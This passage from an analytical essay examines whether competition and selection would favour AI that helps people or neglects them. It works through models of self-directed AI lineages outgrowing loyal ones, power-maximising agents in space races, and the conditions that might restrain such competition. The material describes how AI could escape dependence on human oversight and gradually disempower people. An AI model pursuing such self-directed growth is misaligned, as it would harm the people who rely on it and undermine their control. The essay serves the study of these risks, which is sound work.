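An illustrative case, with made-up numbers, shows how this works. In a normal generation, copies that help multiply by 1.5 and self-directed copies multiply by 2. In a generation with a failure, people restore most of the helpful copies, so these multiply by 0.8, while self-directed copies multiply by only 0.1. A failure happens in one generation in five, on average, and hits the whole lineage. The expected logarithm of growth is

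0.8 × ln(1.5f + 2(1 − f)) + 0.2 × ln(0.8f + 0.1(1 − f)).

At the best value of f, the loss in normal generations from helping slightly more equals the gain in failures. At that point, 0.4 ÷ (2 − 0.5f) equals 0.14 ÷ (0.1 + 0.7f), so f = 24/35, or about 0.69.

| Lineage | Growth in a normal generation | Growth in a failure | Size after four normal generations and one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always self-directed | 2 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
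| Always helps | 1.5 | 0.8 | 4.05 |
| Helps 69% of the time | 1.66 | 0.58 | 4.37 |

The self-directed lineage has the highest average growth factor, 1.62 per generation, but it finishes last because one failure wipes out more than three doublings. If the mixed lineage and the one that always helps started at the same size, the mixed lineage would be about 4.7 times as large after 100 generations with 20 failures.

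If this result held, a developer could solve alignment and build a completely loyal AI, and a rival AI that neglected people about a third of the time would still gradually outgrow it. But selection can only spread variants that somebody has made. If every developer built only loyal systems, there would be no such rival, so a few careless or hostile developers could matter a great deal.

If self-directed copies also recovered at 0.8, the best f would be 0, because helping would still slow growth in normal generations but would no longer provide any protection. The best f falls to 0.53 if self-directed copies recover at 0.2 and to 0.32 at 0.3, and it already reaches 0 at 0.4, half the helpful copies' rate.

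Failures also have to be fairly common for selection to favour helping. If they happened in one generation in ten, the best f would be 0.27, and in one generation in twenty it would be only 0.06. If they were rarer than about one in 29, selection wouldn't favour any helping. So in this model, engineers who made AI more reliable would also weaken the selection for helping.

A mixed strategy also requires copies of the same model to behave differently. If they all did the same thing in each generation, the lineage in the example would do best to help every time. But it would stop helping once self-directed copies recovered at about 0.25, rather than 0.4. Lo and Zhao find more generally that coordination makes helping harder to sustain when people offer only restoration.

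### Restoring the right systems

In the full model, people restore a helpful copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they direct their help. Let p be the probability of a failure, c the fraction of its resources that a copy gives up by helping, and a the AI's ability to restore itself divided by people's ability to restore it. If people offer only restoration, selection favours

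f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)a/(2s − 1),

with anything below 0 counting as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. The first term is the value of helping as insurance. The second subtracts the insurance that self-directed copies get for nothing when people restore them by mistake. The third subtracts the protection that the AI can provide for itself.

If failures happen in 2% of generations and helping costs 10% of a copy's resources, the formula gives the following values of f.

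| People's accuracy | AI can't restore itself | AI's ability is a tenth of people's | AI's ability is a quarter of people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| 90% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

AI does not evolve to help people once it can restore itself about a fifth as well as they can, even if people can tell kind machines from unkind ones with perfect accuracy. If their accuracy is below about 86%, AI does not evolve to help them even when it depends on them completely. Butler's reassurance needs a qualification, because dependence on people gives a machine an evolutionary reason to be kind only if they can tell whether it is.

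People could do much better by also rewarding helpful AI in normal times. If accuracy is 95% and helping reduces a copy's earnings by 10%, a reward of about 11% of its normal earnings is enough to make selection favour helping all the time, even if failures are rare or never happen. Commercial AI works similarly today, since customers pay for systems that are useful to them. But such rewards favour serving whoever can pay, and they stop working if AI systems can earn enough from one another.

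### Systems that need people less

AI could become less dependent on people in two ways. The first is to put resources into its own backups and repairs. If a lineage gets nine units of recovery per unit of resources from helping people and ten from improving its own backups, selection favours putting everything into backups and nothing into helping people. Lo and Zhao find a mixture of the two only when they are exactly equally productive.

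Selection can also come to favour less helping without better technology. If people can restore only a fixed number of systems after a failure, each system's chance of being restored falls as the AI population grows, so helping people gives it less protection. Helping eventually disappears for good if the AI population can keep growing without human restoration. Otherwise, failures keep reducing the population, and helping may return.

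If alignment were solved, developers could resist both changes by building AI that didn't want to become independent. But customers value reliable backups, and a hospital would be unlikely to buy an AI that needed volunteers to restart it. Companies therefore have commercial reasons to remove AI's dependence on people, which is what makes the insurance in the model valuable.

### Who pays to check

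Somebody also has to find out which systems have been helpful. If each careful check costs $10 and produces $50 of benefits, spread equally over 1,000 people, the checks are well worth making, but the person who pays for one gets back only five cents. Economists call this kind of thing a public good, and people tend to leave it to others to pay for it.

In Lo and Zhao's model, some people direct their help carefully and others help indiscriminately. If everyone benefits equally, the careful people carry a burden that the others avoid, so they become rarer until AI has no reason to help anyone. If careful people keep some of the benefit for themselves, the result can depend on how many there are at the start. In that case, carefulness spreads if there are enough careful people to make AI more helpful, since this makes being careful more worthwhile, and dies out if there are too few.

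The problem doesn't depend on people inheriting carefulness, an assumption that seems odd because AI would change completely within a human generation. Customers can stop checking within a year if they see others benefit without checking. The more serious omission is that people can solve such problems together. A government could tax everyone a little and pay one agency to do the checking, as governments already do for food and medicines, and Lo and Zhao acknowledge that such institutions could change the result.

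### Enough help to survive

Even if selection favours AI that gives people some help, it favours the amount that is best for the AI's own growth, which might be too little for people. In Lo and Zhao's model, AI's helpful activity makes the human population grow faster, while its self-directed activity makes the population grow more slowly or shrink. Both effects increase as AI becomes more abundant relative to people.

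If those effects can increase without limit, the share of AI activity that must be helpful for people to avoid decline depends on the harm from self-directed activity divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit from helpful activity. If the harm and benefit are equally strong, people need AI to help more than half the time, so the 69% in the illustrative case is enough. If self-directed activity does three times as much harm as helpful activity does good, they need more than 75%, and at 69% the human population declines. If AI can also outgrow people without their help, that population eventually falls to zero, even though AI systems still spend most of their time helping.

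If AI can't restore itself at all, however, people can recover. As they decline, they restore fewer systems, so failures cut the AI population more deeply. The model therefore supports one part of Butler's reassurance. AI that depends completely on people can do them a lot of harm, but it can't wipe them out without losing its means of repair.

Luck can matter when AI is partly independent. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that had the same starting point and differed only in when failures happened. In these simulations, a larger human population was better able to restore AI, which gave AI more reason to help people. Within ten human generations, AI became helpful enough for lasting growth in the human population in 52% of the simulations. Early failures tended to help people because they slowed the growth of the AI population while the human population was still growing.

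### What the model can and can't show

The model isn't based on measurements of real AI systems. Its AI has only two kinds of behaviour and can't plan ahead, bargain, or influence the people who judge it. The model also usually assumes that AI reaches the favoured mix immediately. When Lo and Zhao simulated the adjustment from a mostly helpful population, the median time to get close to that mix ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or about 12 to 45 human generations if there are 50 AI generations to each human one. Selection could therefore take centuries to undo what designers had built, and people might use that time to change the conditions.

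Boudry and Friederich's objections also apply here. Companies copy features from one another, so other lineages might gain the same advantage as one that helped people. Owners also decide which of their systems to restore, and most would choose the ones that made them money, regardless of what those systems had done for anyone else.

The least certain number may be how often a failure hits a whole lineage, since nobody has a record of such events. The chance was 20% per generation in the illustrative case, but Lo and Zhao use a range of 0.1% to 5% when they test how sensitive their results are. They drew 400,000 combinations of numbers from ranges they thought reasonable, assuming that AI couldn't restore itself and that people offered no rewards in normal times. Selection favoured enough helping in 2.4% of the combinations. This rose to 99.7% with more favourable ranges for four of the numbers,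 and to 36% with the original ranges plus a reward worth 20% of a system's normal earnings. The percentages depend almost entirely on the ranges chosen, and Lo and Zhao warn against reading them as the chances of human survival.

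## Whether good values are at a disadvantage in competition

Competition selects against good values only if having them makes an agent less competitive. In his talk *Can Goodness Compete?* (2025), Carlsmith argues that it might, even in a world where anyone can align AI perfectly. He thinks the strategy-stealing assumption may well fail in important ways, because some rivals would have advantages that agents with good values couldn't copy without giving up those values.

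### What alignment research can't make cheaper

Researchers use "alignment tax" to mean whatever a developer gives up to get AI that does what it should. Solving alignment would remove this tax, but pursuing good aims would still require sacrifices. For example, a mining firm that tells its AI not to poison the river has to buy filters, however well the AI follows instructions.

Carlsmith thinks this is the cleanest way to state the worry about gradual disempowerment, but it captures only part of that worry. People who live on wages would lose their bargaining power to AI even if good and bad values were equally competitive.

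### Races that nobody wants

Carlsmith complains that writers on this subject often treat two problems as one. One is negative-sum competition, such as an arms race between countries that would both rather spend the money on something else. The other is conflict with a rival that doesn't want the race to stop.

In a simple model, two civilisations each own 100 units of resources, and an empty region between them is worth another 200. Each can spend some of its resources on ships, and they divide the region in proportion to what they spent. If both care only about their final total, each spends 50, because that is the best reply to a rival who spends 50. Each finishes with 150, but would have had 200 if they had agreed to split the region evenly without racing. Both would welcome such an agreement if they could trust it, and Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that better technology will help people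 make agreements of this kind.

If a power-maximising agent replaced one of the civilisations, it would spend all 100 of its units on ships, because it has no use for resources except to grow. The other side's best reply is to spend about 41, which leaves that side with a total of 117. The power-maximiser would reject an even split because racing wins it 141 of the 200 units. Refusing to race might persuade a reluctant rival to do the same, but it would give a power-maximiser the whole region. Carlsmith advises against cooperating with this kind of agent.

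A bigger bribe might work. If the power-maximiser could keep its original 100 units and take 142 in the new region, it would do better than by racing, and the other side would have 158 instead of 117. Carlsmith's "locusts" (a label he says he regrets) would refuse even this, because they want to consume resources as fast as possible rather than hold them. He admitted that it was a bit of a cheat to pick a rival that values the very waste one hopes to prevent. But the bribe is risky even against a rival that would take it, because it leaves the power-maximiser with 242 units against 158 for the next contest, a bigger lead than racing would have given it.

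### The race across the universe

Carlsmith's main example of a negative-sum race comes from Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). In Hanson's model, colonists send "seeds" to "oases", such as stars. A seed that survives the journey grows into a colony, which later launches seeds of its own. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so it belongs to whoever lands first. Colonists choose how long to grow before launching, how fast their seeds fly, and how many resources to put into making them tough.

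Let x be the distance a seed travels and T the time between one landing and the next. Colonies at the frontier then advance at a speed of x/T. Let G be the number of seeds that a colony delivers safely to the next set of oases. A line of colonies dies out if G stays below 1. If G is above 1, the colonists have some growth to spare, and they can trade it for speed by launching a little earlier or flying a little further. Whoever does this pulls ahead, so the frontier ends up with the strategy that

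maximises x/T, subject to G ≥ 1.

At that maximum, G normally equals exactly 1, so a colony might launch a million seeds and expect one to survive. The colony gives up everything else it could have produced in order to arrive slightly sooner.

Carlsmith describes this as a race that every participant would prefer to slow down. That fits the beginning of Hanson's story better than the end. Colonists who would rather settle and build something lasting fall behind, leaving at the frontier those who care most about staying there. By then, few of them would want an agreement to slow down.

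Hanson's model predicts that colonists in a hurry would leave vast resources untouched, because they would take only what supports rapid growth. He compares them to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves most of the thick trunks standing. He never estimates what fraction of the universe would be burned, although the title suggests that most of it would be. He was partly trying to explain how colonists could already have passed through our part of the galaxy when astronomers still see so much unused starlight. The paper explains well why a race would be wasteful, but it doesn't show that little would be left for anyone with better values.

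### Other ways to lose

Carlsmith lists several more handicaps that good values might have, some of which also appear among the exceptions to strategy-stealing. An audience member asked whether these could just as easily hold back bad values, and it is easy to think of a bad rival with the same problem for each one.

| Handicap | How it could hold good values back | A bad rival with the same problem |
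|---|---|---|
| Moral constraints | They rule out lying, theft and cheating | A fanatical sect whose rules forbid it to borrow money |
| Harm done by winning strategies | The fastest way to grow may involve suffering or tyranny | A paperclip-maximiser that can win only by burning metal |
| Fragile humans | Someone has to protect them from plagues and war | A dictator who wants to live forever |
| Preventing value drift | Checking every successor's aims takes time and money | Any agent that wants one thing permanently |
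| Persuasion | Some good values may be hard to sell | An ideology that demands misery from its followers |
| Caution | Careful agents stop to think | A tyrant afraid of losing what he has |

Carlsmith acknowledges that when he says strategy-stealing fails, he can choose a rival with any possible set of values, and that it would be astonishing if no such rival had an advantage. He takes some comfort from this, because real competition may never produce the rival that would win.

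Even if good values have no special disadvantage, they are less likely to come first when they have more rivals. If they were as likely as any others to be the most competitive, they would come first half the time against one alternative but only one time in eleven against ten. This requires only that values differ in how competitive they are and that people try many different aims. Carlsmith notes that rankings may also change with the circumstances, since a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land. That makes a permanent winner less likely, whether its values are good or bad.

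People sometimes argue that harmful strategies don't necessarily win, since free societies have outcompeted dictatorships. Carlsmith thinks a hundred years of evidence covers only a small sample of possible political arrangements. The evidence also comes entirely from a period when states needed willing, educated workers, and AI could change that.

Caution may be the hardest disadvantage to overcome, because a careful agent can lose without a fight. One critic of strategy-stealing proposed a game in which a careful player values its own victory at 3, its rival's victory at 2, and a catastrophe that destroys them both at 0. Its ruthless rival values its own victory at 3 and anything else at 0. Each player can take a gamble that wins the game 60% of the time and otherwise causes the catastrophe. If both decline, each has an even chance of winning. The careful player moves first and can also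 surrender.

The ruthless player would gamble if it got the chance, because a 60% chance of 3 is worth 1.8 and an even chance of 3 is worth only 1.5. The careful player can foresee this, so it surrenders, which is worth 2 to it, while gambling first is worth 1.8 and waiting is worth 1.2 (60% of 2). The ruthless player then wins everything without anyone taking a risk or wasting resources. The careful player couldn't win the same way, because its rival has nothing to gain by surrendering.

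This depends on how bad the careful player thinks its rival's victory would be. If it valued that victory at 1 instead of 2, it would gamble. Good values are therefore most exposed to this pressure when the rival is only moderately bad.

### Handicaps that compound and handicaps that stop

The effect of a small handicap depends on whether it compounds. Suppose two agents start with equal resources, but one has good values that make its annual growth factor 1% smaller than its rival's. After t years, it will have 0.99ᵗ times as much as its rival, which is 37% after a century, 0.7% after five centuries, and 0.004% after ten.

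Suppose instead that the two agents expand into space in opposite directions, and the good one travels 1% more slowly. Volume depends on the cube of distance, so the good agent reaches 0.99³ of its rival's volume, or about 97%. Even at 79% of its rival's speed, it would reach about half as much, a figure Hanson uses when he considers slower colonists who follow the fast ones.

The good agent's share never falls below 97%, because the reachable territory is finite. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away faster than anything can follow. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) puts the farthest reachable distance at about 15 billion light years for something travelling at the speed of light, and proportionately less for slower probes that keep stopping to regain speed.

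Extra speed also takes extremely large amounts of energy near the speed of light. Sandberg's equations give the following requirements for a probe that carries its own braking fuel, assuming a perfect rocket and complete conversion of matter into energy.

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Matter converted to energy at launch, per kilogram of payload | Share of the reachable volume |
|---|---|---|
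| 86.6% | 3.7 kg | 65% |
| 98.0% | 40 kg | 94% |
| 99.5% | 180 kg | 98.5% |
| 99.995% | 19,800 kg | over 99.9% |

A power-maximiser that chose the fastest of these speeds would spend about 500 times as much per launch as an agent that settled for 98%, but would reach only about 6% more territory. Collisions with dust and gas might also prevent anyone from going that fast. Sandberg points out that once probes reach such a limit, neither side has a speed advantage.

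An agent with good values could also expand as fast as everyone else and start building happy societies only when no unclaimed territory was left. The instructions to do so would add almost no weight to a probe. If they slowed it by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind after travelling ten billion light years. This applies Christiano's strategy-stealing to expansion through space, and it works well against handicaps that come from spending resources too early. It doesn't help if the fastest way to expand is itself cruel, since the cruelty would happen during the expansion.

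### When a small lead takes everything

The 97% figure holds only if each agent has its own region. If two groups launch from the same solar system towards the same galaxies, the group that travels 1% more slowly reaches each of them second.

Sandberg finds that when each group can see what the other is doing, the one with more resources wins completely. It sends probes of the same mass to the same places as the poorer group and uses its surplus to make them faster. The poorer group could concentrate on a few attractive targets, but the richer group could then do the same. Secrecy, luck, or a speed limit that both groups had already reached might save the poorer group.

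So a compounding handicap on Earth could settle the outcome before the bounded handicap in space begins. A society whose values made it fall 1% further behind its rival each year for a century would start the space race with 37% of its rival's resources, and would lose nearly every galaxy they both wanted. People who find the physics of space reassuring still have to explain how good values would survive until the first launch.

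One commenter on Carlsmith's talk worried that a rush to launch probes would penalise people who want to reflect first. Sandberg's analysis suggests that delay does little harm while technology is still improving. On a journey of a billion light years, a probe that travels at 99% of light speed arrives about 10 million years before one that travels at 98%. A civilisation could therefore spend a thousand years thinking, launch slightly faster probes, and still arrive first. But once probes can't be made any faster, the earliest to launch arrives first, and a civilisation that delays for a thousand years could lose a great deal.

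### Whether first arrivals can keep what they claim

Reaching a galaxy first matters little if a stronger rival can take it later. Sandberg assumes that claimed resources are safe, mainly because an owner who is losing can destroy them, so the invader would use up resources on the invasion and gain nothing. He notes that this threat deters only invaders that want the resources. An agent that wanted its rivals to have less would count the destruction as a success. The threat is also less believable from an owner with good values, who may be unwilling to destroy a solar system where billions of people live.

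If territory is easy to hold, small handicaps stay small, because losing a little ground doesn't lead to losing the rest. If attackers have the advantage, everyone must keep matching the strongest army, and a power-maximiser can spend on weapons what others spend on happiness or art. No one can negotiate an end to the arms race with an agent that likes having weapons. Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident that war in space favours defenders, and he doesn't understand how they can be so sure.

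The commenter who worried about a rush to launch gave a more tentative estimate. They put the chance that space favours defenders at about 80%, and therefore expected to lose only about 20% of the future's value if people did nothing about power-maximising agents. They reasoned that things in space are far apart and reaching them quickly takes a lot of resources, so whoever arrives first can hold a place by using a small fraction of its resources for defence, unless the attacker uses far more. One reason they gave for doubt was that the most efficient large structures may be easy targets because they can't dodge.

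The 20% estimate assumes that nothing would be lost in a universe that favours defenders. But strong defences would also protect territory held by power-maximisers. If such agents had claimed 30% of everything before anyone else reached it, the expected loss would be 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 100%, or 44%. The 20% figure is reasonable only if these agents start out with very little.

It also leaves out vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which a patch of space drops to a lower energy state and spreads at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. The commenter listed this as a separate danger because an agent with few resources could use it to destroy everyone unless somebody policed all settled space. Based on what well-informed people had told them, they thought there was roughly a 40% chance that agents in our universe could cause it. If that is roughly right, good defences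 around each galaxy would not be enough.

### Who would build a power-maximiser

Hardly anybody wants growth with no purpose, so it seems unlikely that anyone would deliberately build an AI to pursue it. But ordinary instructions could come quite close to producing such an AI. A general might tell an AI to make his country's armed forces as strong as possible. A rich founder might set up an AI-run fund that has no beneficiaries and must reinvest all its money forever. If alignment is solved, both systems will do exactly as they were told, and the fund may continue long after its founder has died.

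Competition could also gradually produce power-maximisers, or "locusts". An audience member pointed out to Carlsmith that no full locusts exist yet and that early ones would be only half-locusts. He replied that there would still be a pull towards the extreme. People want money and territory as a means to something else, but those who begin to want them for their own sake spend less on other things and so grow faster.

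Patient savers outgrow everyone else in the same way, even when the difference in spending is small. For example, suppose three charitable funds start at equal size and all earn 5% a year. One spends 2% of its assets on good works each year, another spends 1%, and the third keeps postponing its good works. After 200 years, the third fund owns 86% of their combined wealth. It might still do a great deal of good one day, if the people running it still follow its original purpose.

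In space, the strength of this effect depends on the number of generations. Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection acts on them over a very long time. Sandberg contrasts this with his own earlier work on probes that fly directly to other galaxies, which would involve few generations. In the earlier example, AI systems that spread 10% faster per generation than the rest grow from 1% of the population to a majority after 49 generations, but reach only 1.2% after two. Solved alignment would slow selection further, because a probe could copy its builders' values exactly, and Hanson's result requires colonists who differ from one another or whose values can change.

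In an online exchange, Hanson (2003) made the much stronger claim that unless something controls the entire universe, evolution will eventually leave only the preferences that produce the most descendants. That seems too strong if territory is finite and copying is exact, since the expansion could end long before selection had eliminated the other preferences. *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) makes a weaker claim, that the mix of personalities among colonists depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. They would probably have to coordinate before the first probes leave, because a message sent one year after a probe that travels at 98% of light speed would take 49 years to catch up with it.

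## Whether competition can be restrained

Values that would lose in open competition can still survive if someone limits the competition, either by preventing people from releasing AI with divergent aims or by preventing such AI from using its abilities to gain power. *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, by Guive Assadi of the Center for the Governance of AI, examines what this would require.

Guive Assadi calls the result of failure an evolutionary future, one that competition produces and that almost none of the people previously in charge would have chosen. In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he says that the people living in such a future will probably find it reasonable, because societies tend to work better when their members like how things are. Their approval therefore wouldn't show that anyone had chosen it.

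### How farming spread

Assadi's main example is farming. Farmers got more food from each piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and usually won fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming, or die. After thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer, although early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases. The writer Jared Diamond called the adoption of farming the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody decided on it. A band could refuse to farm, but it couldn't stop its neighbours from farming.

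He admits that nobody from the period left a written complaint about it. The evidence of worse health also concerns early farmers, and their distant descendants have done much better. But the example shows that many sensible local decisions can change the whole world without anyone choosing the result.

Modern life seems less constrained. Countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which probably reduces their growth somewhat, and many people have no children because they don't want any. Assadi suspects that this freedom is temporary. People live far above subsistence because economies have grown faster than populations, but the laws of nature probably limit how efficient technology can become. If output stopped growing and the population grew by 1% a year, an income of fifty times subsistence would fall to subsistence in about 390 years. Digital minds could copy themselves,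 and if their population doubled every year, the same fall would take less than six years.

Technology also changes too quickly now for competition to eliminate every slightly inefficient practice. If progress slowed, competition would have more time to do so.

### What could prevent it

Assadi names three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future. One is a world government, which could ban practices that help in competition but that nobody wants in the long run. Countries might form one gradually by handing power to international bodies, or one country might conquer the rest. The Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%. A similar jump could put a country that already had 15% far enough ahead to rule everyone, although no state has ever governed the whole world.

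Strong multilateral coordination would let rivals restrain one another without a ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of fishing licences, divided the sea into numbered places, and drew lots for the places. Each boat then moved along one place every day, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves. Governments have also cooperated to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. These cases are encouraging, but an AI model that a company uses only internally is much harder to see than a boat in the wrong place.

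A strong defensive advantage would let people ignore their rivals. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life long after farmers had taken over the nearby mainland, because they were hard to reach. Distance in outer space might protect people in the same way, if defenders have the advantage there.

### A lower bound

Assadi argues that if none of these conditions holds, it is hard to see how people could avoid an evolutionary future. The chance of one is then at least the chance that all three conditions fail:

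P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

He doesn't put in any numbers, but a few examples show how the result depends on them.

| Chance of a world government | Chance of strong coordination without one | Chance of a defensive advantage without either | Chance that none holds |
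|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 51% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 50% | 30% | 7% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.8% |

To get the bound below 1%, someone who thought the conditions equally likely would have to give each of them a chance of about 79%. That is a lot of confidence, especially for the second condition. If countries have failed to form a world government, they probably find it hard to agree, so people should usually be less confident that they will coordinate. Assadi's main point is that people need several confident beliefs about the future to dismiss the danger. He doesn't defend any particular probability.

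The real chance could be much higher than the bound, because a condition might hold and still not help. A world government could misjudge what a new technology would do in a thousand years, or its leaders might not care. If people had an 87.5% chance of meeting at least one condition but only an 80% chance of then using it well, the chance of an evolutionary future would be 30% instead of 12.5%.

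Restraint also has to last. A government with a 0.1% chance of collapsing each year has a 37% chance of surviving for a thousand years, but less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving for ten thousand. A short period of restraint could be enough if people used it to decide what would happen afterwards, for instance by agreeing on rules before anybody launched a space probe. Assadi sets aside the possibility of meeting another civilisation, which would restart the competition.

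### Whether anything else would be enough

The bound assumes that only these three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future, but luck could too. Competition might happen to produce a world that people would have chosen anyway, which by Assadi's definition isn't an evolutionary future. He says in the interview that he cares more about whether people have a choice than about whether they would like the result. The formula therefore works better as a bound on the chance that nobody gets to choose.

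Good values might also not be a disadvantage in competition. If strategy-stealing works, meaning that people can copy whatever strategies their rivals use, those who start with most of the world's resources could keep their share without a government, an agreement or a strong defence. They might still waste a great deal of it on competing, but they would decide how to use the rest. Competition might instead favour other values but work too slowly to matter, because AI systems copy their aims exactly and run out of new territory within a few generations.

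These exceptions weaken the premise but do not refute it. If they gave people a 20% chance of escaping after all three conditions had failed, the bound in the second row of the table would fall from 12.5% to 10%. Someone almost certain that strategy-stealing works could lower it much further, but would then be relying on another confident belief about the future.

Assadi could reply by broadening his categories. He already treats groups that compete hard now and pursue their values later as relying on a defensive advantage, and he says the line between a world government and strong coordination is blurry. But if he broadens the categories to cover every possible escape, people should also assign them higher probabilities, which lowers the bound.

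### How AI could help rivals agree

Rivals often fail to make agreements that would benefit both because neither can trust the other's future behaviour. Suppose two countries dispute 100 units of land, and both know that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. The war would destroy 20 units, and the winner would take the remaining 80. Fighting is therefore worth 48 units to the first country and 32 to the second, so both would prefer to divide the land 60–40.

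But suppose owning 60 units would make the first country stronger, so that it would win a later war 80% of the time. It could then threaten war and demand 80 units, leaving the second country with 20. If the second country expects this, it will fight now, because 32 units from fighting is better than 20 from waiting.

A deposit could solve this problem. If the first country would lose a deposit of more than 20 units by making a new demand, it would have no reason to make one. Assadi mentions a proposal of this kind for environmental treaties, in which countries put up large sums before they join. But both sides have to trust whoever holds the deposit. Cryptographic services might eventually hold it without a bank or a court. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman have suggested "treaty bots", machines that the two sides build together to enforce their agreement.

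AI could also help each side verify the other's claims. A country may want to prove that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack without revealing where it keeps its missiles. Some cryptographic methods let a person prove that a statement is true while keeping everything else secret, and Assadi thinks that future versions might work for such facts.

He is less convinced by the common prediction that very capable AI systems will show each other their code and so coordinate almost perfectly. If they resemble today's systems, their code may be about as hard for them to read as our brains are for us. Rivals might also hide tricks in software they write together. A 2015 programming contest asked entrants to write inspection software for a nuclear disarmament treaty that looked sound but secretly allowed cheating. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as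 a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

Even if alignment were solved, a developer that gave its AI honest aims might still be unable to prove this to a rival, who would suspect it of choosing other aims. No proof or deposit would help with a power-maximiser that doesn't want an agreement.

### Values that never change

AI might also keep values from drifting after people have agreed on them. In the past, values changed partly because people died and their successors disagreed with them. Assadi points out that AI systems need not age, and that people could copy them or reset them to an earlier state if anyone noticed a change.

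Comparing copies can make a record very reliable. Suppose three computers each store the same instructions, and each independently has a 1% chance of corrupting a particular instruction within a century. If the computers go by the majority, the chance of ending up with the wrong version is about 0.03%. With five computers, it is about 0.001%. They can repair any damaged copy and repeat the process for as long as they have power.

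This protects only against independent faults. It would preserve an instruction that was wrong from the beginning as reliably as a correct one. If a government in 1700 had been able to do this, it might have preserved slavery and the belief that kings rule by divine right. People today are probably also making some moral mistakes without knowing which ones they are.

Assadi says that humanity would have chosen its future if "some group of humans" had once decided what goals to give the AI systems in charge. By that standard, five generals could make the choice for humanity, and everyone born later would have no more say than under an AI with its own aims. Locking in values can therefore prevent an evolutionary future and still end human control for nearly everybody. A less drastic option would be to preserve only a procedure, such as regular elections, and let each generation decide the rest,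 although some generation might vote to abolish the procedure.

### What restraint would cost

Any power strong enough to stop unwanted competition worldwide could also do terrible things. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a totalitarian world government could be unusually stable. Its rulers would see no foreign country with a better way of life, and they could let the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. They could also forbid all change, which is easier than working out which changes would threaten them. Hanson has suggested that even a well-meaning world government might slowly decay, because nothing would compete with it.

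Carlsmith fears that restraining competition could lead to tyranny and stagnation, and he also sees a practical difficulty. Whoever did this would have to foresee new threats, prevent splits within the government, and stop its values from drifting, while still letting people experiment and change their minds. It isn't clear that anyone could do all of this.

Trying to restrain competition through a world government could therefore make the future worse. Suppose a campaign for world government reduced the chance of an evolutionary future from 12.5% to 8% but raised the chance of permanent tyranny from 1% to 6%. If the two outcomes were equally bad, the campaign would do slightly more harm than good. For this reason, Assadi suggests that coordination between countries may be more promising than a single government.

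He also notices that, awkwardly for his own argument, the more someone believes that competition shapes history, the less they should expect from deliberate efforts to change it. That is a good reason for modesty, but the effort isn't hopeless, because modern governments, unlike Stone Age farmers, have the means to reach a worldwide agreement.

### Leaving one kind of AI unbuilt

A much narrower restriction would avoid some of these drawbacks. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes that governments stop companies from building AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. Companies could still build self-driving cars, which act autonomously but only drive, and brilliant general systems that answer questions but don't act on their own. Aguirre thinks such tools could provide most of what people want from AI, including new medicines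 and faster science.

He argues that many of the dangers would remain even if alignment were solved. A handful of companies could absorb much of the economy, and states might go to war to stop a rival from getting ahead. He also thinks nobody could control a superhuman AI, but this at least partly contradicts the assumption that alignment is solved, so his case is weaker under that assumption, though still substantial. Solving alignment might also make the ban harder to keep, because each developer would believe its own forbidden system was safe.

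The proposal relies on control of hardware. Anyone can copy software for almost nothing, but training the most powerful AI takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch them, and another, TSMC, makes the vast majority of the chips. Manufacturers could build in security features like those that make a stolen phone useless. A chip might connect only to approved chips, or stop working unless somebody kept renewing its licence. Its response time could also show roughly where it was, because no signal travels faster than light. If a chip answers a message within two milliseconds, it can't be more than 300 kilometres from the sender.

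Governments would use these features to cap the computing power used to train and run AI. Until they had passed detailed regulations, they could make developers of systems with all three properties liable for any harm, even if nobody had been negligent. Developers of safer kinds of AI would face only the usual rules.

In Assadi's terms, this is multilateral coordination, but it requires few participants. Aguirre says that at least the United States and China would each have to decide that superintelligence wasn't in their interest. He concedes that attempts to stop great powers from developing something they badly want have a poor record. But great powers have sometimes held back by choice. For example, no army has bred genetically engineered soldiers.

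Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and it would eventually affect ordinary computers. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing power needed for a given performance at recognising images fell by a factor of 2.5 every year. At that rate, a system just over the cap would need only about 1% as much computing power five years later. The line between a tool and an autonomous AI would also be hard to enforce, because a user can give a passive system a goal and a way to act, then let it run by itself.

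Aguirre doesn't want the ban to be permanent. People could build more independent systems later, once they understood how to do it safely and humanity as a whole had agreed. This makes his proposal less likely than a world government to lock in a mistake.

### The slowdown of 2026

By the autumn of 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies were publicly calling for slower AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that companies must improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing harm has time to catch up. He still opposed giving up the technology, partly because that might leave it to authoritarian states. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with him almost immediately.

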